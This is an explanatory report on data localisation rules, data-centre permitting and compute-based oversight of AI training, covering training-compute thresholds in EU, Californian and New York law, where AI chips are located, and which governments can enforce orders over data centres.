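# Data localisation, data-centre permits and the oversight of AI training

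## What are data localisation, data-centre permitting and compute oversight?

Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country, or a ban on sending it abroad. Data-centre permitting covers the planning, environmental, building and grid-connection approvals that a data centre needs. Under compute oversight, a newer idea, public authorities try to learn who is using very large amounts of computing power ("compute") to build AI models, check what those developers are doing and stop them if necessary. All three affect the same buildings, which raises the question of whether rules about where data and machines must be located also help an authority oversee AI.

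A government that wants to know who is training very large AI models can ask developers without requiring them to keep their data or chips in its territory. The European Commission did something similar in late August 2026, when it sent AI companies requests for information about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies, and a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. The companies replied even though nothing in the EU's AI Act obliges developers to keep chips or data in Europe. But the Commission can send requests only to developers it already knows about, and the replies are the developers' own accounts. To check those accounts, or to find developers who have not come forward,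 an authority has to turn to the machines and the companies that run them.

### Training, inference and FLOP

To train a model, a developer processes enormous amounts of data on chips and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rules on how models are used would not be enough to address the most serious risks. A copy of a model runs on comparatively few chips, so nobody can reliably find every computer that has one. Thieves may run copies of a model that its developer never released. A model may also do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer uses it. A large training run is easier to find because it uses thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data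 centre.

The usual unit for the size of a training run is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Laws use the total for the whole of training. *Neu*, an article in the German outlet Digital Magazin, warns that even official documents confuse this total with FLOPS, the number of operations per second.

A training run's total operations equal the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the running time. If 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second run at 40% of that speed, the cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second and passes 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Passing 10^26 would take more than nine months, or 29 days with ten times as many chips.

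One can also estimate training compute from the model. For the common kind of language model, a rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Neu* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure. The two calculations need different records, which different companies hold. Whoever runs the chips knows their number, type and hours of use, while only the developer knows the number of weights and tokens for certain.

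### The layers of a data centre

Several companies are usually involved between the data-centre site and the AI model trained there. The bottom layer is the site, with its buildings and power supply. An operator runs the data centre, and a cloud provider rents out the chips or computing time on them. The customer who signs the rental contract is often the model developer, but may be a subsidiary or a reseller.

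These roles can be split among several companies, as they are at the campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trains and runs models. According to the companies' own announcements in 2024 and 2025, Lancium developed the site and its power connection, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle supplies the chips as a cloud service, and OpenAI is the customer and AI developer. An official who asked Lancium about the campus could learn a good deal about its power supply but probably nothing about the model.

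Researchers do not always separate the layers in the same way. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) counts a company as an operator if it either runs the facility or provides cloud services from it, which merges two of the layers. This does not affect the paper's broader point that a foreign company may control a data centre on a country's soil, so the location alone does not settle which government can get an order obeyed there.

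### Why compute is thought governable

A trained model is a file, as are the data and code used to make it, and people can copy all of them at almost no cost. Chips can't be copied this way, and Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four properties of chips.

Large amounts of compute are detectable, since tens of thousands of chips need a big building, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. Compute is also excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips and a cloud provider can close an account, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. It is countable too. An inspector who knows how many chips a cluster has, how fast they are and how well they are connected can work out whether it could complete a run of a given size. Finally, few firms make the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced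 ones. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the more advanced generations, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors in the figures the paper cites. Those shares are several years old and have probably shifted, but the steps in the supply chain are still hard for newcomers to enter.

These properties are less useful for oversight than they first appear, because detecting a data centre does not show whose training run is inside it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, note that clusters doing inference need constant internet traffic to serve customers, while clusters doing training typically read data stored on site. This difference may tell an operator what sort of work is under way, but it does not identify a model or its dangers.

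The same essay describes the limits of compute oversight. Better algorithms and cheaper chips keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires, so smaller clusters will be able to produce what only a giant one can today. Some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models of GPT-4's class used. The power to see and ration compute could also be abused by governments against citizens or by large companies against rivals. Heim and colleagues would therefore confine oversight to industrial-scale AI computing. That seems right as far as it goes, because the case for oversight through compute is good for the few developers at the frontier but weakens each year after a capability first appears.

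### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a law's duties apply. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, as consolidated on 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this amount is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also decide to place a model in that class, whatever its FLOP count. According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against hostile use, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

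California's threshold is ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives it as more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights according to the scores. Much of that work consists of running the model, so it resembles inference, but the statute expressly counts it as training. Including integer operations also matters because chips can do part of the work in simpler number formats, which a count of floating-point operations alone might miss.

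New York has adopted the same figure and nearly the same wording, but its law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to a note in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026). Its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to pass 10^26, so the law covers a company before its training run ends. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those with revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

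Compute thresholds are a rough way of deciding which developers to look at first. In March 2024, according to Heim and colleagues, three or four existing systems exceeded 10^25 and none exceeded 10^26. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the EU threshold of 10^25. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had made no commitment, and the July 2026 text still uses 10^25. Thresholds may also miss dangerous models. California's legislature conceded in its findings, included in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks as well.

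Whether the EU and New York rules apply to a model hardly depends on where the chips are. The EU rules apply to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained, so a developer who trains a model in Norway and sells it in Paris has the same EU duties as one who trains it in Paris. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models still in research before they reach the market. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes New York's law as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. So if localisation helps, it must do so in some way other than extending the reach of these laws, such as by making it easier to find a training run or obtain its records.

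### Five kinds of localisation rule

People use "data localisation" for rules that have quite different effects. The kinds below can overlap in a single statute.

- Keep a copy at home. The company may store and process the data anywhere so long as a copy stays in the country. ECIPE's *Restrictions to Cross-Border Data Flows* gives the example of the Swedish Bookkeeping Act, under which companies had to keep annual reports and balance sheets in Sweden for seven years.
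- Store only at home. The Reserve Bank of India's directive of 2018 requires payment companies to store payment data only in India; they may process a payment abroad, but must then delete the data there and bring it back.
- Process at home. Russia's personal-data law obliges whoever collects Russian citizens' data to record, update and store it in databases located in Russia.
- Transfer abroad only under conditions. China's Cybersecurity Law obliges operators of critical information infrastructure to store personal and "important" data in China, and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it out.
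- Buy only from providers free of foreign control. France's law of May 2024 on the digital space comes close: state bodies that entrust particularly sensitive data to a private cloud must choose a service that protects it from access by non-EU authorities.

These rules affect oversight differently. A rule requiring a local copy of data puts the records within inspectors' reach but doesn't move the chips. A rule requiring local processing brings the machines, and the people who run them, into the country. A rule about foreign control may not move anything, but it changes which government the provider must obey. Data residency, a provider's contractual promise to keep a customer's data in a chosen region, is a business arrangement and not one of these rules.

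Counts of data localisation rules vary with the definition. The OECD found close to a hundred measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two thirds were of the strictest type, which requires data to be stored and processed locally and forbids its transfer abroad. The Hinrich Foundation gives the exact tally as 96 in place and four in draft. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that opposes most such rules, had already counted 144 restrictions in 62 countries, so it must have used a broader definition. Both the OECD and ITIF counts show growth over time.

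Few of these data localisation rules would apply to a training run, because they cover specific types of data. The OECD lists personal, health, telecommunication, banking, insurance and mapping data, among others. The text that developers gather from the public internet mostly falls outside those types, and so do the weights of a finished model, unless a government interprets a loosely defined category such as "important data" to include them. For example, a hospital's patient records may have to stay in the country even though the model that a developer later adapts to them was trained on another continent.

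Japan's economy ministry, METI, lists four purposes for data localisation rules: protecting privacy, giving regulators access for audits, national security and building up a domestic digital industry. Access for audits is the closest to AI oversight, and financial supervisors have the longest experience of it. A permit is an authority's consent to build or run something on a particular site. For a data centre, it settles matters such as land use, noise, water and the load on the grid, in stages that differ from country to country. Legislators designed neither localisation rules nor permits with AI safety in mind, although the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would bring the two together. A permit mostly binds whoever builds on the site, a localisation rule whoever holds the data, and a compute threshold the model's developer. The cloud provider can see how many chips a customer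 rents and for how long, but none of the three AI laws described above requires it to tell anyone.

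## What decides where AI compute is built, and do localisation rules move it?

An authority can send an inspector to a data centre on its own soil, but it usually needs another government's help to inspect one abroad. The argument that localisation aids oversight therefore depends partly on whether rules about data bring compute into the country. Testing this requires knowing where AI compute is and why companies put it there. Nobody has a complete register, and the existing counts measure such different things that China is ahead of the United States in one and far behind in another.

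### Counting regions and counting chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the AI chips that anyone can rent. It lists every cloud region that six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered in October 2023, and which of Nvidia's AI chips customers could rent in each. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, which a customer picks when renting computing time. The providers had 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, had graphics processors (GPUs) suitable for AI. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States 22, so the two together had almost as many as the rest of the world.

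The age of the chips matters more than the number of regions. The H100, Nvidia's newest at the time, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch region. The A100, from 2020, was available in eighteen American regions and nine Chinese ones, but most regions in China had only the V100, from 2017. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also sorted the other countries by which chips were available there. Fifteen countries, the "Compute North", had A100s or H100s and so could host serious training. Thirteen, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which are slow for training but adequate for running finished models. Everywhere else is "Compute Desert", including all of Africa except South Africa. They argue that a government in the Compute North could demand an audit of the algorithm and the data before a training run starts on its soil, while one in the Compute South could at most decide which finished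 models run locally.

The data probably can't support this. The census counts a region with a few hundred old GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands. Providers keep the quantities secret, and none of the ten experts interviewed could or would give a number, though they generally thought that American regions were larger. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips, private clusters and state supercomputers. Finland is in the Desert category because its one cloud region had no GPUs, yet the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani has 11,912 of them. The three labels describe what a customer could rent from six companies in the autumn of 2023, so they are only a loose guide to which governments could oversee a training run.

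Counting chips reverses the order of the two leaders, putting the United States ahead of China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements, supercomputer rankings and records of notable models to find about 500 systems of AI chips from 2019 to early 2025. Each was on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. The American systems were equivalent to 850,000 H100s, the Chinese to 110,000 and those in the European Union to 50,000, based on a rough conversion of every chip into the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The American lead over China is thus about five to one by share of performance and nearly eight to one in H100-equivalents, presumably because the conversion counts the fast low-precision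 arithmetic that newer chips have and older ones lack.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Their dataset includes about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. They checked each country's share against other public reports and think the overall pattern holds, but the figures for China are doubtful. In the data, China's share rises to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falls, and they cannot tell whether the change was real or came from gaps in the data.

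Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the dataset, gave the same split for May 2025. More recent figures are less direct. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's AI compute had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use most of it. A country's share of all AI chips can therefore differ a good deal from its share of frontier training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but that figure covers data centres of all kinds. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which draws on Epoch's database of notable models up to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute, but it assigns each model to the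 countries associated with it, which may not be where the chips ran.

Announced projects are more spread out. In mid-2025 Epoch listed a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi, a 3 GW campus in South Korea, 1.5 GW in Saudi Arabia, and about 1 GW each in France and India, alongside several American sites of more than 1 GW. Epoch describes many of its performance estimates for these projects as very rough, and companies announce more than they build. Still, the United Arab Emirates had no rentable GPUs in the 2023 census, so a country's share of AI compute can change within a few years, given enough power, money and chips.

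### Power, permits and capital

Power is the first constraint on where AI compute is built. xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW), as much as 250,000 households. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading systems had doubled every year since 2019. If that continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They expect power to limit growth before chips or money do. Cruzes (2026) points out in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* that a data centre with a saturated grid connection can take on no more work, however much capital is available, and that one that has used up its water permit cannot run at full capacity in a hot summer.

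Permits affect where data centres are built mostly through power and water. A multi-gigawatt campus needs approvals for its grid connection and often for its own generators. Neighbours may also object, and such objections have led some local governments to declare moratoria on new data centres. Pilz and colleagues expect "severe permitting" difficulties at 9 GW and think companies will respond by splitting a training run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. If power shortages push developers towards many medium-sized sites, an inspector at any one of them would see only part of the run, and the sites may be in different countries.

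Most countries would run short of capital before power if they tried to build a leading AI system. The hardware in Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion. On the same trends, the leading system of 2030 would need about $200 billion in hardware and another $90 billion for the buildings. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) counts a little over $200 billion in sovereign AI funding announced by governments across the Global South between 2024 and 2026. That total, from dozens of states, is roughly the projected hardware cost of the 2030 system.

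India's programme, for example, has 34,381 GPUs spread over 14 cloud providers, or about 2,500 per provider on average, according to Syed and colleagues. If every chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its rated speed, an average provider would need about four months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and more than three years to complete one of 10^26 FLOP, the Californian threshold. Capacity on this scale is useful to universities, start-ups and companies that serve Indian users, but it would not attract a frontier developer. Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive less than 4% of new data-centre capacity worldwide, according to the same paper, although the Gulf projects may raise that share if completed.

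### Chips, habit and latency

The United States can influence where advanced chips go because so few firms make them and an American company, Nvidia, supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute by Stanford HAI's count. Since 2022, Washington has restricted exports of the best chips to China. As a result, no provider in the 2023 census offered the H100 in China. Nor did any offer the H800 or A800 there, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the export limits before Washington tightened them.

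Export controls cannot explain why cloud regions in Brazil and Switzerland also had only V100s. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed offered two other explanations. New chips may reach Nvidia's home market first and then spread, in which case the gap should close with time. Or the concentration may sustain itself. The first companies to train large models were mostly American, so cloud providers put their biggest clusters in the United States, and when demand grew elsewhere, developers could train on those clusters without much loss of performance. One interviewee said there was "no point spreading the capacity everywhere" when so few customers do groundbreaking development. Pilz and colleagues give a similar account. American firms trained 18 of the 25 largest models in Epoch's records, and the three largest American cloud companies already had 68% of the world cloud market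 in 2019.

Evidence since 2023 partly supports both explanations. Chips have spread, but the American share in early 2025 was about the same as in 2019, even though the total had grown enormously. That looks more like a self-sustaining lead than a delay in delivery.

Latency, the delay between a request and its answer, gives providers a reason to put inference near customers. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, cite measurements of less than 20 milliseconds for traffic within a region and more than 80 to 100 between continents. The longer delay makes a voice assistant work less well. Providers have no comparable reason to put training near customers, because no user is waiting for a training run. Consistent with this, the older, slower chips in the census were spread more evenly over the globe than the newer ones.

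### What localisation rules attract

The location of data centres matters to businesses mainly when they cannot use all of them on equal terms. A briefing paper from CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, points out that differences between countries' rules on data flows are one reason why location may matter. A bank that is not allowed to send customer records abroad has to store and process them in its own country, and if it wants to use an AI model on those records, it has to run the model there too.

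AI companies already cater to demand for local processing. Anthropic's inference_geo setting lets customers control where a model processes their requests, and Amazon and Google offer their own regional controls. These controls set where inference happens. The provider copies a finished model to chips in the chosen region, and the training may have happened on another continent months before. The products are good evidence that customers care where their data goes, but not of how many chips anyone installed as a result.

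Training on data that cannot leave Europe may be an exception. One expert in the census study said in effect that European organisations needed to train GPT-4-class models on such data, and would have been surprised if the cloud providers were not responding. France and the United Kingdom did have as many regions with A100s as with V100s, which fits this account but also fits the simpler explanation that both have AI developers who want good chips nearby. A developer who adapts a finished model to a hospital group's records usually needs a tiny fraction of the compute that produced the model. Localisation rules would attract a frontier training run only if the data they cover were a large and indispensable part of the training material, and they mostly don't cover public web text.

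A quick comparison of countries doesn't suggest that strict rules are associated with advanced compute. Kässi and Lehdonvirta grade national laws on sending personal data abroad from 0 (no rules) to 6 (a regulator must approve every transfer). The table lists some of their grades beside the census counts.

| Country | Strictness of transfer law (Kässi and Lehdonvirta) | Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 (Lehdonvirta and colleagues) | Of these, regions with A100s |
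|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 22 | 18 |
| India | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| European Union | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Russia | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 6 | 27 | 9 |
| Egypt | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Russian law requires companies to process citizens' data in the country, yet none of the six providers rented out GPUs there. Western sanctions are enough to explain this. But the table doesn't show whether such a rule would draw compute to a country where companies are free to build, because the countries in it differ in size, wealth and much else.

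### The econometric evidence

Kässi and Lehdonvirta tried to isolate the effect of localisation rules by following 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. Of these, 71 adopted a law of grade 4 or higher, meaning at least as strict as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most of these laws allow data to be transferred abroad under certain conditions, which is milder than requiring it to stay in the country. They compared the number of data centres that opened each year before and after adoption with openings in countries that had not, or not yet, adopted such a law.

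Across all countries, adoption was followed by about 0.7 additional data centres a year, but the margin of error includes zero. The increase was clearer in countries whose industries sell mostly to final consumers and so handle a lot of personal data, at 1.3 data centres a year, or about a third above the earlier level. There was no measurable change in poorer countries or in those with industries further up the supply chain.

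Several checks support reading this as an effect of the laws. Openings weren't rising faster in the adopting countries before the laws, and neighbouring countries didn't lose data centres. The estimates were larger for stricter laws. Cryptocurrency mines, which process no personal data but would benefit from a general policy of attracting data centres, showed no effect. The main weakness is that the consumer-economy result is no longer significant after correction for testing six groups of countries (p = 0.18). It is strongly significant (p = 0.001) if the influence of extreme values is also limited. I think some effect in consumer economies is likely, but far from certain.

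The paper also contains a small model of how a rule could shrink the use of compute and still fill domestic data centres. Suppose that renting compute abroad costs p_R per unit, that domestic compute costs more, p_L, and that the law forces a share ω of all computing to stay at home. A firm then pays an average price of p_R + ω(p_L − p_R). A stricter law raises ω, and with it the price, so the firm computes less in total but does more of it at home. Domestic compute grows as long as

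p_R(1 − α + αω) > αωp_L,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly extra compute stops paying off. Take α = 0.5, a foreign price of 1 and a domestic price of 1.5. If the law raises the compulsory domestic share from 20% to 50%, the average price goes from 1.10 to 1.25 and total compute falls by about 23%, while domestic compute nearly doubles. Local firms bear the cost. Where domestic compute is cheaper to begin with, firms already use it and the rule changes nothing.

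None of this evidence is directly about frontier training. Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted data centres of all kinds, left out laws for single sectors such as banking or health, and did not model the specialised chips that training requires. They note that a country could gain data centres and still depend about as much on foreign frontier compute. *Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, covers facilities closer to those used for training. It applies a similar method to the largest cloud providers' announcements of new zones, and finds no evidence that stricter transfer rules led to more new zones, even in the richest or largest economies. The thesis attributes siting mainly to energy, economies of scale and existing networks, and suggests that providers meet the rules through legal and organisational changes instead of new buildings. A null result from so few events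 can't rule out a modest effect, but together the two studies suggest that giant clusters are not a large part of what localisation attracts.

The compute that localisation attracts is mostly for inference, which the thresholds in AI laws leave out. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this omission is a mistake. Developers can get more out of a model by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times, so a capability that might take 10^26 FLOP of training in one design could need only 10^24 in another that uses more compute for inference. If the paper is right, authorities will take more interest in local inference clusters than they do now, but they would still learn little from them about a training run in progress elsewhere.

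### China, where the rules conflict

China has strict data rules and a shortage of the best chips. Kässi and Lehdonvirta give its transfer regime their highest grade and cite China as an example of a large consumer economy where such a law should attract investment. A developer who wants to train on Chinese user data has good reason to do it in China. American export controls make that harder, and domestic chips fill only part of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

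Chinese developers can respond to chip export controls by bringing chips into China or training abroad. Epoch found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. In 2025 the press reported that Chinese engineers had carried training data to Malaysia to use rented chips there. Renting chips abroad avoids these controls, a gap that the sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act want to close. It need not break Chinese data rules either, so long as the training data includes nothing classed as personal or "important". When export controls and data rules conflict, the supply of chips seems to have more influence on where training happens, because a developer can use other data or move it on a hard drive but has no substitute for a missing cluster.

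### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly tried to control directly where compute is built. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put conditions on exports of AI chips to countries other than close allies, and would have capped the share of a company's compute in given countries. If the cap for a country were, hypothetically, a tenth, a company could place one chip there for every nine it had elsewhere, so it could expand abroad only by also expanding at home or in allied countries. Data localisation tries to pull compute towards the data, but the rule would have kept most compute in place regardless of localisation requirements.

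The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, before companies had to comply. That month, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and run with American partners. Under a cap, the partners' share of the campus would have depended on how much they built elsewhere. To enforce the cap, the Commerce Department would also have needed to know each company's total compute and how much of it was in each country. Researchers now have to piece this information together from press releases.

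## Which governments have authority over a data centre?

A data centre falls under the law of the country where it stands, but other governments often have a legal claim as well. The company that runs it and the developer training a model there may have their headquarters abroad, and the model's customers may live in yet another country. How much a localisation rule adds to a government's oversight depends on the authority that government already has.

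### Territory, nationality and market

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may apply its law, and two of them matter most for data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state has authority over conduct in its territory and, as Richardson and colleagues point out, over conduct that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. An American company that runs a data centre in Chile therefore has to obey both Chilean and American law.

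A third ground for authority is that the developer sells its model in the government's market. Lawyers would mostly treat this as a form of territorial jurisdiction, since the sale happens in the state's territory, but the data centre's chips can be anywhere. Similarly, a car maker with a factory in Mexico has to meet German safety rules to sell cars in Germany, and German officials can keep unsafe cars off the road without entering the factory.

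A developer can escape some of these claims more easily than others. It can escape a claim based on territory by moving the training run to another country. Escaping the authority of the cloud provider's home government means renting from a company of another nationality, and few companies have clusters big enough for a frontier run. Escaping a market regulator means giving up the customers in that market, which a developer is unlikely to do if the market is as large as the EU.

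### Legal claims and practical control

A government with a good legal claim may still be unable to get an order obeyed. International law gives states much freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but very little to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. So the United States may require an American company to hand over records it keeps in Chile, but it can't send agents there to take the servers. It has to put pressure on the company through its managers, offices and bank accounts at home.

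Practical control over a training run means being able to get records, cut off service or seize machines. Only the host country can lawfully seize the machines without another government's help, and it can also have the power disconnected. The cloud provider's home government can order headquarters to produce account records or close the customer's account, which an employee can do remotely. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether such orders work depends on the government's power to enforce them, the company's willingness to cooperate and any agreements between the countries involved.

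Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing, decide what to do about it and act. Cruzes works for Ciena, which makes network equipment, but writes in a personal capacity. The distinction is useful for oversight because a ministry may own a building full of chips and still depend on a foreign company's technicians to learn which jobs are running on them.

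A developer's home government can sometimes restrict access to a model by giving orders to the developer, without taking any action at a data centre. The newsletter *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, whether or not they were in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two strongest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer the same day. If this account is right, even foreign customers who had paid to have their requests processed on local chips lost access. The order applied to the use of finished models. It is less clear whether American law would support an order to halt a training run abroad, but the government would be addressing the same company.

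### Who runs the data centres outside the United States?

Nationality jurisdiction is useful for oversight only if companies run a lot of compute outside their home countries. Richardson and colleagues tried to estimate how much. They searched 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned data-centre projects in 123 of them, leaving out the United States. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. They first asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". Then they read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves and recorded who paid for, built and ran each project.

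Most projects did not disclose how many chips they had, so Richardson and colleagues used investment value, $360 billion in total, as a proxy for compute capacity. The table gives their results by the nationality of the operator (operators here include cloud providers).

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
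| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects, but those projects made up almost half of the total value. Twenty-six countries had American operators but no Chinese ones, and eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia, had the reverse. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both American and Chinese operators.

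Richardson and colleagues use these figures to estimate how much of the world's compute the American government could claim authority over. They assume that 54% of capacity is on American soil, based on a figure from the market analysts Synergy Research Group. Adding the American-operated share of the rest gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76, or 76%. Using the share for AI projects instead gives 80%.

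The main weakness is that 53% of the projects, with 36% of the value, had no identified operator. American companies' share of value outside the United States could therefore be anywhere from the reported 48%, if they run none of these projects, to 84%, if they run all of them. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. The missing data are unlikely to be random, since planned projects often have no operator yet and some governments, China's in particular, publish little about their projects.

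The dataset certainly understates China's share. Chinese companies have 5% of the value, even when their data centres inside China are included. That is well below China's share of the supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded. The paper also says that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value outside the United States, but that figure counts Chinese companies in China as foreign, and without them it is about 49%.

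In the supercomputer figures, which are closer to frontier training, the United States had 75% of performance, China 15% and everyone else 10%. If American companies run half of that last 10%, the American government can claim authority over about 80% of the total. That is close to the original estimate, but only 5 points of it come from companies' nationality, compared with 22 in the calculation by Richardson and colleagues. For the largest training runs, the American government's authority over its companies abroad has so far added little to its authority at home. The planned campuses in the Gulf and Asia could change this.

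Companies that count as operators in the study also vary in how much they could do for a government. Richardson and colleagues treated a list of American firms as operators by default, subject to a manual check. The list includes Equinix, which mainly rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix can shut customers out of the building or cut their power, but it would know much less than Amazon or Microsoft about what a customer's machines are doing. The 48% is best read as the share of investment for which there is a company the US government could send an order to.

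### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments that build data centres to become more independent usually focus first on having them on their own territory. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish three levels at which a country can have or lack control: the amount of AI compute on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chipmakers. They counted the cloud regions of nine providers, which were the six American and Chinese firms in the team's 2023 census and the European firms Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud.

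A study that counted cloud regions by territory found 225, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. In 24 of those countries, customers could rent chips suitable for training, while the other nine had only chips for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* describes the same study but gives the number of countries as 34.

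The EU's position looks much weaker when regions are counted by who runs them. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Even if all six European-run regions are in the EU, foreign companies run the other 21 of its 27. At least 61 of the American-run regions must be outside the United States. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI compute that is both on their own territory and run by their own companies. They add that the count leaves out smaller local providers, which may matter in their home markets.

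Chinese companies run 30% of the regions in this count but account for only 5% of the investment value in the 775-project dataset. The count doesn't reflect the size of each region, and the investment figures leave out much of China, so Chinese companies' share of compute is probably between the two figures.

Hardly any country has control over the chip makers. Only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers, and American companies supply more than 95% of the chips, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. This gives the US government power mainly over new deliveries. It keeps some influence after installation because many advanced chips need driver updates, security patches and licence servers from abroad, as Scale AI points out. Scale AI sells AI services to governments, so it has an interest in persuading them not to spend their whole budget on buildings.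 A cluster that stops getting updates would probably keep working for some time, so a foreign government couldn't stop a training run within days by withholding them.

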